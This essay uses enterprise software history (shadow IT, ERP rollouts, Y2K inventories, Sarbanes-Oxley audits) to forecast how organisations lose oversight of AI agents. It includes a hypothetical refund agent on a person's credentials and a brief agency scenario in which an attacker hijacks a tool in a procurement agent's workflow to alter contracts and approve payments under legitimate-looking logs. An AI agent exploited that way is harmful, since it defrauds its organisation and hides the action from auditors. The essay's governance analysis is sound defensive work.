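# What enterprise software rollout history predicts about losing oversight of AI agents

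## What it means to lose oversight of software that acts

Oversight of software is an organisation's ability to say which programs it runs, who is responsible for each, what each may do and how to stop it. This is fairly simple when one central department buys and installs everything. It gets harder when individual teams bring in their own programs, as they did with spreadsheets, then online services, then small office bots that copy figures from one screen to another. Teams are now adopting AI agents in much the same way, often alongside a large central system that the organisation watches far more closely, so the earlier rollouts may help predict how this one will go.

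### Systems, accounts and agents

The large central system is usually an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which runs finance, purchasing, payroll, stock and similar functions from a shared database. When a warehouse clerk records a delivery, the stock count goes up and the accounts department sees a debt to the supplier, without anyone retyping the figures.

Shadow IT is software or services that staff adopt or build for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval, such as a customer list that a sales team keeps in an online service it signed up for. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, a review of 107 academic works, distinguish this from business-managed IT, which a business team also runs itself, but openly and by agreement with the IT department. The same customer list could fall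 into either category, depending on whether the IT department knows about it and has agreed to it. One survey they cite found that 80% of employees used software the IT department had not approved.

An internal control is a procedure or system rule meant to prevent or detect error, fraud or unauthorised action, such as a rule that a second clerk must telephone a supplier before anyone changes its bank details. Auditors also use the term for all of an organisation's controls together. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes internal control in this wider sense in *An Introduction to Internal Control* as the system of rules, processes and procedures by which an organisation runs efficiently, reports accurately and complies with the law.

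Programs, like people, have to log in to the systems they use. A machine account is a login for a program instead of a person, such as the account a backup program uses to copy the ERP database every night. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a wider category in *non-person entity (NPE)*, which includes hardware and whole organisations as well as programs. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service. The backup program needs one to reach the storage service where it leaves its copies. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms restricts the word to the record that ties an identity to such a password or key, but office usage is looser. If a program logs in with a person's password, the system it logs in to will generally treat it as that person.

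An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in a loop, with limited human input. An agent asked to rearrange a delivery might read the supplier's email, look up the order, find that the warehouse is full on Tuesday and book Wednesday. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and treats the loop as the feature that separates an agent from a workflow or a single prompt. An agent need not be a product that anyone bought. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a working definition in which an agent reaches a language model, turns its output into actions in a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings. They point out that a script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition as well as a commercial coding assistant can.

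### Showing an invoice, paying it, and deciding whether to pay

Delegated authority is the power to read, change, spend or send that a person or organisation has given to software. To see how much of it a program holds, suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $4,000.

A simple program with read access finds an invoice and shows it on a clerk's screen. If it shows the wrong one, the clerk has a chance to notice before any money moves.

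A bot can follow fixed rules and pay an invoice if the amount is under $5,000, the purchase order number matches, and the warehouse has recorded the goods. An invoice that fits no rule stays in the queue. The bot can spend money, but someone wrote its rules beforehand, and anyone who reads them can work out what it will do with any invoice.

An agent might be told only to pay valid invoices promptly and query anything odd. It sees that an invoice's price is 3% above the order, finds an old email in which a manager seems to accept an increase, and pays. That may well be the right decision, but nobody wrote a rule for it that a reviewer could have read in advance. The limits on the agent come from what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls its action space, meaning the tools, permissions and systems within its reach. A reviewer who wants to know the worst an agent can do therefore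 has to rely much more heavily on its permissions than they would with a bot, whose rules they can also read.

Moving from a bot to an agent can be a small step for the person building it. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, a builder can have an event such as a new email start a fixed flow of actions, or can give the agent instructions for working out the best actions itself. Companies can already install something close to the invoice case. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* covers an agent inside an ERP product that monitors a mailbox for suppliers' invoices.

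In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a job means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, and that someone must be accountable for the result. They want stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider. Drafting the email is different because a person can discard the draft. By that test, the agent that pays also needs stricter limits, even if a company can sometimes get its money back.

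### The refund agent

An analyst in a company's finance team spends part of every morning on refunds. Customers write to a shared mailbox, she checks their orders, and she posts the refunds she thinks are justified. She gets tired of this and sets up a refund agent that runs on her own login, reads the mailbox, decides which requests to grant and posts the refunds to the ERP system. It works well enough that her colleagues stop thinking about refunds, and then she changes jobs.

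The story is invented, but she could act it out without unusual skill or special permission. Microsoft's beginner's course *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* teaches people to build an agent that starts when a new email reaches a monitored inbox. Event triggers in Copilot Studio can only use the credentials of the agent's author, so other people may reach data and systems through the agent that their own accounts could not. Microsoft shows a warning about this before publication. By default, builders can also use their own credentials for an agent's tools. Administrators can block this, but agents that run in the background or on a schedule then fail, because a person has to sign in each time the agent uses a tool.

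The agent in Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent* has a safer design. It also reads customers' emails from a shared inbox and works inside an ERP system, but it runs as its own user with preset permissions, and its user ID appears on every record it changes. People review its incoming and outgoing messages. Microsoft, the ERP vendor, gave it much less authority over refunds than the analyst gave her agent. It cannot post documents or create credit memos (the paperwork of a refund), and Microsoft tests that it hands refund requests to a human.

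If she leaves the company and the IT department closes her account, the agent probably breaks, and the finance team might learn how its refunds worked only when they stop. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* covers this problem in Power Automate, the automation product where builders edit such triggers. An orphaned flow is an automation with no valid owner. It can fail if it depends on the departed owner's account, and only users with the right privileges can see it.

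It is arguably worse if she moves to the marketing department. Her account stays open, so the agent keeps issuing refunds under her name until somebody removes her old permissions. Microsoft's script for finding orphaned flows would miss this one, because it looks for flows with no owner in the company's directory, and she is still in the directory.

### Four questions to ask of it

Probably no one outside the team knows that the agent exists, because the IT department sees the analyst's login reading the mailbox and posting refunds, just as it did before she built the agent. Canale and Soulis put the question of whether anyone outside the team knows about a system ahead of their other questions. They cite a study of 27 shadow systems that organisations had found and then phased out, replaced, or kept under the management of either the IT department or the business team. An organisation has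 to find a system before it can do any of these things. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that organisations keep a registry of agents, have staff periodically check it against the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it.

While the analyst worked in finance, she was responsible for the agent, if only informally. After she leaves the department, her old manager may assume that her successor has taken it over, and the successor may never have heard of it. In Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), the New South Wales government asks for a named owner for each agent from the start, which would help here if somebody updates the name. The ERP records make the problem worse because they show the analyst posting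 each refund herself, so an auditor with a question about one of last week's refunds would take it to her, though she had no part in it.

The agent's purpose is to handle refunds, but it can do anything her login permits through the tools she connected, which could include changing customers' bank details. If the login can both raise and approve a refund, the agent also breaks segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program can both start and approve the same sensitive transaction. And any stranger can put text in front of the agent by writing to the mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar, illustrative scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that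 access, changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took those actions. The weak point in that scenario is that the company reviews permissions only once, and the refund agent did not have even a launch review.

It is also hard to decide how narrow an agent's permissions should be. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST consultation paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, among other questions, how to hold an agent to the least privilege it needs when its builders cannot fully predict what it will have to do. The problem is much milder for a bot with fixed rules.

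The analyst can stop the refund agent if she remembers it. An administrator could stop it by disabling her account, but would have to know which account to disable, and doing so would also lock her out of her new job. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), in an addendum to its technical standard for AI, provides for authorised staff who can watch a system in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it. Stopping the refund agent would not reverse the refunds it had already paid.

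An oversight gap is a question that the organisation cannot answer. A gap can exist without causing damage, since the refund agent might pay every customer correctly for years. An oversight gap is also different from shadow IT. If the analyst had told the IT department about her agent at the outset and agreed who would do what, it would have counted as business-managed IT, but her move could still have left nobody responsible for it.

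### How a precedent can support a forecast

Agents spread in ways that resemble spreadsheets or office bots, but that resemblance alone is weak evidence that companies will lose oversight of them. Harmless products, such as office chairs, also spread team by team. To forecast what will happen with agents from a past outcome, we need to name the mechanism that produced it, check that the mechanism is present now, and say beforehand what observation would count against the forecast.

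One prediction is that companies will fail to list many of the agents their teams run. The mechanism comes from Klotz and colleagues, who sort the causes of shadow IT and business-managed IT into enablers, which make it easy for a team to get its own software; motivators, which make it worth the trouble; and missing barriers, which leave little to stop the team. All three are present in the refund example. A beginner can use the tools, the analyst wants her mornings back, and the default settings let her agent use her credentials. Canale and Soulis also argue that agents make building a tool nearly free, so unapproved software should multiply faster than before. They state that this is an argument and that their model measures nothing, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect has been.

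Checking for the mechanism also means looking for barriers that did not exist last time. An administrator who can forbid borrowed credentials across a whole environment has a kind of control that few companies had over spreadsheets, and if enough administrators use it, the precedent could be misleading. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a search of laptops and cloud accounts at a range of ordinary companies, conducted independently of the companies' own inventories (their maintained lists of agents, with the owner, purpose and permissions of each), that found few agents missing from those inventories. The historical record supports five predictions that can be tested in similar ways, and some already have better evidence than others.

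Much of the record consists of audits and interviews. An audit is strong evidence about the organisation it examined, but organisations that kept good track of their software rarely become case studies, so audits tend to make failure look more common than it was. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 works, 56 of which gathered data through case interviews. These interviews help explain why a team built its own system, but they are a poor way to estimate how many teams did.

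The evidence on agents is newer and more mixed. Incidents show that something can happen, but not how often. Scans count real software, but only the kinds the scanner can recognise. Controlled experiments are cleaner but so far small. Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 synthetic agents on a single workstation, and they consider that too few to rank detectors. Surveys reach many more companies, but security vendors that sell tools for managing agents funded many of the surveys, and managers cannot report agents they don't know about.

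## ERP rollouts in the 1990s and the systems that survived beside them

In the 1990s many large organisations tried to replace their scattered programs with a single ERP system. These organisations are a hard test for the idea that organisations lose track of software, because they had just spent heavily on putting everything in one place. Most of the evidence comes from close studies of a few of them and from audits of US agencies preparing their computers for the year 2000.

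### What an ERP system contains

An ERP system consists of modules that each handle one kind of work, such as purchasing or finance. The modules all use the same database, so each supplier has only one record.

ERP vendors sell much the same program to thousands of companies, and each company adapts it by filling in configuration tables. The entries might set the tax rate for each country, or the amount above which an order needs a manager's approval. Hanseth and Braa (1999), in *SAP as Emergent Infrastructure in a Global Organization*, report that local adaptations of SAP R/3, a leading ERP product of the decade, involved thousands of such settings. User roles limit what each person can do, so a warehouse clerk might be able to record a delivery but not pay for it. If no setting produces the behaviour a company wants, its programmers can add custom code, but they must check it, and sometimes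 redo it, whenever the vendor releases a new version. Interfaces carry data between the ERP system and anything outside it, such as an old production-planning program or the company's bank.

An administrator can print a list of an ERP system's settings, roles and custom programs, because they are all stored in the system. Interfaces with other systems are harder to account for. The administrator can see that the ERP system sends out a file at two o'clock every night, but may have to ask around to learn who uses it.

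### How a dependency goes unrecorded

People can also take data out of an ERP system without building an interface. Suppose a buyer at a pump manufacturer exports a report of open orders every Monday. Many of the delivery dates are wrong because suppliers phone to say that parts will be late and nobody has time to update each order. She spends ten minutes correcting the dates in a spreadsheet and saves it on a shared drive. A production planner notices that her dates are more accurate than those in the ERP system and starts planning the week's work from her file. A few months later, he links his workbook to hers so that his schedule updates automatically.

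Neither of them has broken a rule. The ERP system's log records that the buyer ran a report, which is part of her job, but not her corrections or the production plan that now depends on them. If the IT department asked every team to list its systems, she probably wouldn't think to mention her spreadsheet, and the planner might mention only his own workbook. The company is likely to learn about the link when she goes on holiday, or when an upgrade moves a column in the report and puts the wrong dates in the schedule.

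The ERP data also gets worse. Everyone who needs accurate dates knows to look in the buyer's file, so no one has much reason to correct the official record.

### One system for 72 sites

Managers expected ERP systems to solve what the management scholar Thomas Davenport, quoted in *Implementing multi-site ERP projects*, called "the fragmentation of information in large business organizations". In 1998, the chief executive of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian producer of fertiliser, metals and oil, said the company's strategy required "one organizational structure and one business support system in Europe".

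Hydro's European fertiliser division had 72 sites, many of which belonged to companies it had bought and then left largely alone. Each site had its own computers and programs. In August 1994 the division's managers decided to put all of them on SAP by the middle of 1999. Hanseth and Braa studied the project through about 25 long interviews, some 15 shorter conversations, internal documents, and visits to sites in Norway, Italy and the United States. *The Control Devolution: ERP and the Side-effects of Globalization* (Hanseth, Ciborra and Braa, 2001) is based on the same case and argues that companies adopt ERP to gain control and can end up with less of it.

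The project team built a pilot for one factory and one sales office in Germany, which needed three months of heavy support before it worked properly. When the team compared the pilot with what other sites needed, it found more than 1,000 issues, each requiring a change to the system. Some differences were local habits that a site could have given up. Others came from national laws on tax, accounting and the environment, or from transport, since one region shipped fertiliser by rail and another by river. Local managers and staff, who had been sceptical of the project, took over much of the design work and got their own requirements into it. The division ended up with a variant of SAP for each site, all linked and with a lot in common.

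Those links made the system difficult to change. One employee in Hydro's oil division compared SAP to concrete: "it's very flexible until it sets". A company that installs SAP has fewer interfaces to maintain, but they are so much more complex, and change so much more often, that maintenance becomes very expensive, according to a passage of the 2001 paper quoted in Kailash Awati's blog post *The ERP paradox* (eight2late, 2011). One upgrade at Hydro took SAP out of service for nine days. Because the modules share data, a change to one can affect work in all the others, so staff have to test everything. Consultants had done most of the development and left when their projects ended, presumably taking much of their knowledge of the system with them.

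Data also kept flowing out of the central system, into spreadsheets and onto the company's intranet. The SAP project itself helped spread Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared databases, which its teams used to share documents across Europe and introduced to many parts of Hydro that had not used it before. Some local teams set up their own Notes databases for the project. The Italian team developed its own system and did not use the central one, although its job was to help bring the division onto common software.

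The project replaced several old systems, and Hanseth and Braa judge that the division was changing much faster than it had before SAP, though much more slowly than top managers had hoped. Calling the project a failure would be too strong, also because they wrote while the work was still under way. They interpret the case through actor-network theory, which treats software as an actor that can form alliances with people, but a reader can accept their account of the events without accepting the theory.

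A bigger limitation is that nobody counted the division's undocumented dependencies before and after the rollout. Headquarters clearly found the new system expensive to change and the effects of changes hard to predict. That doesn't establish that it understood its software less well in 1999 than in 1994, when almost every available technology was in use somewhere in the division. By contrast, *ICT and MNE reorganisation*, which covers other multinationals, finds that ERP can increase headquarters' control over distant subsidiaries, at the risk of making them less adaptable. It suggests that managers might deliberately limit what headquarters can see by letting subsidiaries use different ERP systems. Both findings could be right, because an ERP system can give headquarters a better view of the transactions inside it while some of the work moves to places that headquarters cannot see.

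### Why people kept their own systems

Hydro's managers settled local objections by customising SAP, but the central team at Central Queensland University in Australia could not meet local requests quickly. The university began using PeopleSoft, another ERP product, for student records in July 2001 and for finance a month later. *Why Do Shadow Systems Exist after an ERP Implementation?* (Behrens and Sedera, 2004) draws on interviews with 11 people there and on 27 documents.

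They define a shadow system as one that duplicates some or all of the data or functions of an organisation's official systems. This differs slightly from shadow IT, because the IT department may know all about a shadow system. The first of the three they looked at, "Pete's tracker", belonged to an individual and tracked an academic's consulting funds. The second, MyInfocom, was a website showing student enrolments, which a faculty's own web team built with money and developers from the dean. The IT division itself built the third, a reporting service called Impromptu.

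The reasons were mostly practical. Getting a class list out of PeopleSoft took 26 steps in two separate applications, which the researchers confirmed by watching a demonstration. Requests for improvements could take six months or a year, or go unanswered. Part of the delay came from an audit. At the end of 2001 the Queensland government's auditors qualified their opinion of the university's accounts, meaning they could not accept them in full, and in 2002 the university put fixing the problems they had found ahead of the faculties' requests. Pressure to improve control of the central system therefore probably encouraged people to work outside it.

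Behrens and Sedera attribute all this to a gap between what people need and what the ERP system gives them. If the gap is wide enough, somebody with the time or money fills it. This is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. All 11 interviewees used, sponsored or developed a shadow system, and the researchers did not compare them with a department that had managed without one. The three systems also arose under almost identical conditions, including slow processes and poor relations between departments, so we can't tell which conditions mattered most. Behrens worked at the university, which may have helped her get candid answers but also made her less of an outsider. Behrens and Sedera acknowledge that nobody knew how often shadow systems outlast an ERP rollout.

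The study's best evidence about oversight concerns Impromptu, the IT division's own reporting service. An employee of the division pointed out that people questioned why the faculty needed its own website, but not why the IT division needed Impromptu. Both systems made up for weaknesses in PeopleSoft, but people accepted Impromptu because it came from the IT division. An inventory that covered only software outside that division would have missed it.

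In *The Relation of Shadow Systems and ERP Systems* (2016), Huber, Zimmermann and colleagues studied an insurer with 1,300 employees, an electronics company with 5,500 and an engineering company with 47,500. They interviewed 17 people and described 12 shadow systems. For each system, they asked whether its data belonged in the ERP system and whether the ERP system could have done the same job.

| Overlap with the ERP system | Number of systems | Example |
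|---|---|---|
| Data and function both overlap | 3 | A database for preparing offers for special products |
| Partial or unclear | 6 | A program that stamps drawings taken from the ERP system |
| None | 3 | Tools for editing graphics and video |

Nine of the 12 therefore had at least some overlap with the ERP system. The insurer's case closely resembles the buyer's spreadsheet. Its ERP system did not summarise benefits well enough, so each employee used their own tool to combine ERP data with information from elsewhere. At the engineering company, the database for preparing offers was connected to a second shadow system that did technical calculations, so anyone replacing the database would have needed to know about that system too.

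The three systems with no overlap show that using other software doesn't always mean the ERP system has a gap, as when a marketing team edits videos. The sample is far too small to show how common any of this is. The study covered one process or department in each company, and half of the 12 systems came from the electronics company's marketing department.

Huber and colleagues note that people find shadow systems by deliberately looking for them or during maintenance projects. Managers then have to decide what to do with them. In *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology*, also about three companies, managers chose to re-engineer the systems or move some of the work to the IT department in 62% of cases.

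### The Year 2000 inventory

At the end of the 1990s, almost every large organisation faced the same maintenance project. Many older programs stored years as two digits, which made 2000 indistinguishable from 1900, so in 2000 a pension program might have calculated that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Bad dates could also come from other organisations' computers, so to prepare, an organisation had to know which systems it ran and what each of them exchanged data with.

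In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, set out five phases for federal agencies to follow in fixing their computer systems. In the awareness phase, executives learned about the problem and appointed someone to run the repairs. In the assessment phase, the agency listed its systems and decided which mattered most. Programmers then converted, replaced or retired systems (renovation), tested the results (validation) and put them into use (implementation).

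GAO placed the inventory in the assessment phase. It wanted agencies to record each system's owner, the part of the agency's work it supported, its internal and external interfaces, and whether its source code still existed, since programmers could not repair a program without it. Agencies also had to check equipment that IT departments did not usually manage, including telephone switches and the systems that ran their buildings. GAO did not ask them to record what each system had permission to do, which had little bearing on dates, so even a perfect Year 2000 inventory would not have shown what authority agencies had delegated to their systems.

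Many agencies found the assessment difficult. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest had finished it, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost of repairs. The Navy finished its assessment six months late. It had five full-time staff to oversee repairs to more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 PCs and servers, according to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998).

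The chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion later said that no federal agency had a complete IT inventory before the problem arose, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). This is one official's judgement, not a measurement, but GAO's audits of individual agencies fit it well. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration did not have a full list even of its mission-critical systems. A review in GAO's *Defense Computers* series found that the Army had incomplete and inaccurate information about its systems and interfaces. The Defense Department had a central database of its systems, but GAO's *Defense Computers* (1997) called for improvements before anyone relied on it for Year 2000 work. The following year GAO was still recommending a comprehensive and accurate inventory for the whole department, according to Nextgov's *GAO report hits DOD Y2K efforts*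 (1998).

In a 1997 review, GAO found that the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had left thousands of programs developed by staff in the field out of its Year 2000 inventory. Local staff had written these programs for their own needs, much as the analyst in finance built her refund agent. The agency had a serious reason to make its inventory complete, but it still left out the kind of software that a central office is least likely to know about.

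Agencies that did the work learned a lot about their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency could see for the first time which hardware, software and licences each part of the organisation had. The Department of Housing and Urban Development mapped how its systems connected to one another and to outside partners, then ranked the connections by risk and tested the riskiest. The Defense Department traced how information moved through each of its main missions, which it called "thin line" analysis, to identify the systems each mission depended on. Tracing information this way is more likely than a questionnaire to find something like the buyer's spreadsheet, because it starts from the work and does not rely on people to think of everything they use.

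Even with a good list, an organisation couldn't repair other people's computers. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates in 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems.

### What the deadline changed

Despite these problems, the repairs went well. In May 1997, 21% of mission-critical systems at the 24 largest agencies were ready for the date change. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%, and most of the errors that followed were minor. Agencies had managed without complete inventories for decades, which raises the question of what was different this time.

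Managers acted partly because they could picture the failure and knew they would have to answer for it. Anne Reed, chief information officer at the Agriculture Department, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when people realised that programs would stop without proper attention from management, and that managers would be held accountable if they did. In an ordinary year, an incomplete inventory doesn't create the same pressure to act. It causes small problems at unpredictable times, and a busy manager can keep putting off the work of completing it.

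However, the deadline alone was not enough. It was known long in advance, yet GAO describes the government as slow to begin. Progress came after outsiders started checking. A House subcommittee gave agencies report cards, which the Energy Department credited with getting senior managers' attention. The White House budget office required quarterly progress reports from May 1997 and, according to GAO, told agencies in April 1998 to make their reports of completed phases consistent with GAO's guide. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Because the checks and the funding came as the deadline approached, we cannot tell from the record how much the deadline would have achieved without them.

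The deadline also shaped what agencies looked for. GAO told them to put mission-critical systems first and allowed them to leave marginal ones until later, which was sensible when there wasn't time to repair everything. The 99.9% figure covers only the mission-critical systems, not small programs that individual offices had written for themselves. A spreadsheet that handled dates correctly would have caused no trouble in January 2000, however many people depended on it.

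There is much less evidence about what happened to the lists afterwards. GAO wrote its review of the lessons within nine months of the date change, when many agencies still considered their inventories valuable and the housing department had already reused its documentation for other projects. GAO did not check the agencies' own accounts of what they had learned. It suggested that Congress create a chief information officer for the whole government, and according to GAO's page on the report, a 2002 law set up an office with most of the duties GAO had in mind. That gave someone central responsibility for federal IT, but it doesn't show whether agencies kept their inventories current.

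The fullest later account, the National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), concerns the Air Force, whose Year 2000 preparations took more than five years and involved 108 bases. It found that the Air Force made little formal effort to use this work to improve how it managed security, although the two jobs overlapped. One Air Force office called this a fundamental flaw and a matter of the service's priorities. The finding covers only one service and concerns security more than inventories, so it is only indirect evidence that the inventories fell out of date.

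## Financial control law and ERP, 2002 to 2026

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 of the act gave companies with shares on US markets a deadline that, unlike the Year 2000 one, returns every year. Managers must assess whether their company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and the company's external auditor must test them. Companies have to publish the results, so researchers can compare those that had ERP systems with those that did not.

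### What companies had to document and test

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 1977 law required companies to maintain cost-effective accounting controls, as Ge and McVay (2005) point out in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. But a company generally had to disclose serious problems with those controls only when it changed auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly added requirements for assessment and disclosure. From August 2002, section 302 required executives to state their conclusions about their controls in the company's regular reports. An executive who knowingly certified a report that broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

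Section 404 took effect for all but the smallest companies in November 2004. *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control* (Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich, 2007) reports that until then, auditors had to test the output of financial reporting (the published accounts) but not the process behind it. Suppose a company reports that it owes its suppliers $40 million. Before section 404, an auditor could check only a sample of the invoices. Under section 404, the company also has to show how an invoice gets from the mailbox into the accounts, what check catches a false or duplicate one, and whether that check worked. The auditor then tests the controls independently.

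A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls serious enough that a significant error in the published accounts might not be caught. If the tests turn up even one, the auditor has to describe it publicly and give an adverse opinion on the controls.

This applies only to software that affects the accounts. A production planner's weekly scheduling spreadsheet would probably fall outside it, unless the company also used the file to value its stock. Section 404 therefore produces at best a partial inventory of the company's software, though someone from outside the company examines it every year.

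### General IT controls

An ERP system can carry out many checks automatically, such as blocking payment of an invoice that is higher than the purchase order. An auditor can test that rule once and rely on it for thousands of invoices, but only if nobody could have switched it off in the meantime. General IT controls are the procedures that protect all such rules, and auditors usually group them into access, change management and operations.

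Access controls determine who can log in and what each person can do. An auditor might test them by checking whether staff who left during the year still have open accounts. Under change management, someone should approve and test changes to programs and settings before they reach the live system. The auditor might pick 25 changes and ask for the approval and test results for each. Operations covers running the system day to day, including backups and overnight jobs. The auditor might check whether anyone noticed when a transfer of payroll data failed.

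A failure in change management can undermine the other controls. If a programmer can alter the live system without approval, a test showing that the invoice rule worked in March is weak evidence that it still worked in September.

ERP vendors advertised their built-in controls as a way to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Kumar, Pollanen and Maheshwari (2008), in *Challenges in enhancing enterprise resource planning systems for compliance with Sarbanes‐Oxley Act*, studied four medium-sized and large companies with operations in the United States and Canada. None of their ERP systems could meet all the requirements without modifications or add-on software. All four companies had to analyse and document their existing systems in detail, and the work was long, expensive and still incomplete. The companies saw security and segregation of duties as the main technical obstacles.

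### Checking who can do two things

A user who can both create suppliers and approve payments to them can invent a supplier, enter his own bank account number, submit an invoice and approve it. The ERP system will record an ordinary purchase. If the company gives the two functions to different people, he needs an accomplice to commit this fraud.

To find every user in this position, the company first has to decide which pairs of functions clash. With n sensitive functions, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Ten functions give 45 pairs, which a manager could go through in an afternoon. Two hundred functions give 19,900, and adding one more creates another 200. Most of those pairs will probably be harmless, but someone who understands the business has to decide which ones are.

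Once the company has a list of clashing pairs, software can check each user's combined permissions against it. Suppose a clerk who maintains supplier records moves to a job approving payments. An administrator may add the new role and forget to remove the old one, and the clerk could then invent a supplier and approve payments to it. A review of one role at a time would miss this problem because each role is acceptable by itself.

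The comparison covers only the functions recorded in the software. If the company splits its 200 functions evenly between an ERP system and a separate payments system, each system can check 4,950 pairs, for a total of 9,900. The other 10,000 pairs have one function in each system, so neither system's own check will cover them. This is a good reason to keep sensitive functions in one place, because every system a team keeps beside the ERP system makes the check less complete.

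The problem is simpler at small companies, where three people in an accounts office can't divide up the work very far. Ge and McVay found that weaknesses in segregation of duties sometimes went with too few accounting staff. Some of the companies that Hermanson and colleagues studied responded by adding manual reviews and approvals.

### What companies disclosed

Ge and McVay collected disclosures that companies made under section 302 between August 2002 and November 2004, before section 404 took effect. They found 493 material weaknesses at 261 companies. Forty-five concerned segregation of duties, and only 14 concerned technology. The most common underlying problem was a shortage of resources for accounting, such as too few qualified staff. Companies were more likely to disclose a weakness if they were smaller, less profitable or more complex.

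The totals also depend on how hard people looked for weaknesses. After allowing for size, profitability and complexity, Ge and McVay found that companies with large audit firms were more likely to report a weakness, perhaps because those firms have more to lose if they are sued and search more diligently. A company that reported none might have had excellent controls, or its auditor might not have looked hard enough.

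Hermanson and colleagues then looked specifically at IT, using the first reports under section 404. They found 109 companies with 254 IT-related material weaknesses.

| Kind of IT weakness | Number | What companies described |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 72 | Staff could change inventory records that fed the accounts |
| Change management | 32 | Poor control over who authorised and tested changes |
| Documentation | 18 | Missing descriptions of controls and key processes |
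| Spreadsheets | 16 | No protection against unauthorised changes |
| Disaster recovery | 15 | No month-end or year-end backups of the accounting system |
| Segregation of duties | 15 | An IT director who also ran the network with the highest level of access |
| Application controls | 7 | Users could post entries to months that were already closed |
| Other | 79 | |

Access is by far the largest named category. Some of its weaknesses could also have counted as segregation of duties, but the researchers put each weakness in only one category. The inventory case, at Computer Network Technology, contributed to material errors in the company's published accounts. Other companies had not removed access for staff who had left, or had no periodic independent review of who had access to what. For the same reasons, the finance analyst's refund agent could have kept running after she changed jobs.

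We can't tell from these figures how common IT weaknesses were, because Hermanson and colleagues selected companies that had them. Other counts suggest they were a small part of the total. Technology accounted for under 3% of the weaknesses in Ge and McVay's sample, and in a third study, which Hermanson and colleagues cite, seven of 58 companies with material weaknesses had problems with their information systems. But an IT weakness may be a sign of wider trouble. *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses* (2009) found that companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more material weaknesses, and more errors in their accounts, than companies with only other kinds of weakness. Bad IT controls could have caused the errors, or careless management could have caused both.

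### Whether ERP improved control

Morris (2011), in *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems*, tested the vendors' claim by comparing the section 404 reports of companies that had installed ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with those of matched companies that had not. The ERP companies were less likely to report weaknesses, both in company-wide controls and in controls over particular accounts. This is better evidence than a survey of satisfied customers, because auditors had tested the controls and had no obvious reason to favor the software.

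Another explanation is that well-run companies are more likely to install ERP systems and would have had good controls anyway. Matching helps if it pairs companies that are similar in the ways that matter, but management quality is hard to find in a financial database. Ge and McVay's results make this explanation more plausible, since control weaknesses were more common at companies that were doing badly, and a company losing money is also less likely to have a large sum to spend on software.

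Survivor bias could matter too. Morris's work on internal control drew on an earlier sample of 91 companies that had announced ERP projects (*Survivor Bias In Firm Specific Longitudinal Studies*, Morris 2012). By the end of 2009, only 50 still had their own share-price data. Of the other 41, six had filed for bankruptcy, 12 had left the main exchanges, and most of the rest had merged or been bought. Morris tested whether the missing companies distorted his results on shareholders' returns and concluded that they did not. That is reassuring about returns, but a company whose ERP project went disastrously wrong could still have dropped out before an auditor reported on its controls.

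Comparing sites within the same company is a better way to address the rival explanation, because good management at head office should benefit all of them. *Does Information Technology Reduce Corporate Misconduct?* (Heese and Pacelli, 2023) did this with 5,733 US factories, warehouses, shops and other facilities between 2005 and 2017. Companies usually install ERP at some sites before others, so the study compared sites that had it with sites that did not yet, while allowing for changes that affected the whole company. After a site adopted ERP, its regulatory violations fell by about 1.1% and its penalties by about 17%. A site's earlier violations did not predict whether it would get ERP, which makes it less likely that managers were installing the system where they were already reducing violations.

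The violations involved areas such as workplace safety, labour law and the environment, so the study does not confirm Morris's finding about accounts. It does show that ERP can improve compliance, and differences between companies don't easily explain the improvement. In the published version, Heese and Pacelli (2025) report larger effects where sites had added advanced analytics and where the workforce was less resistant to new technology.

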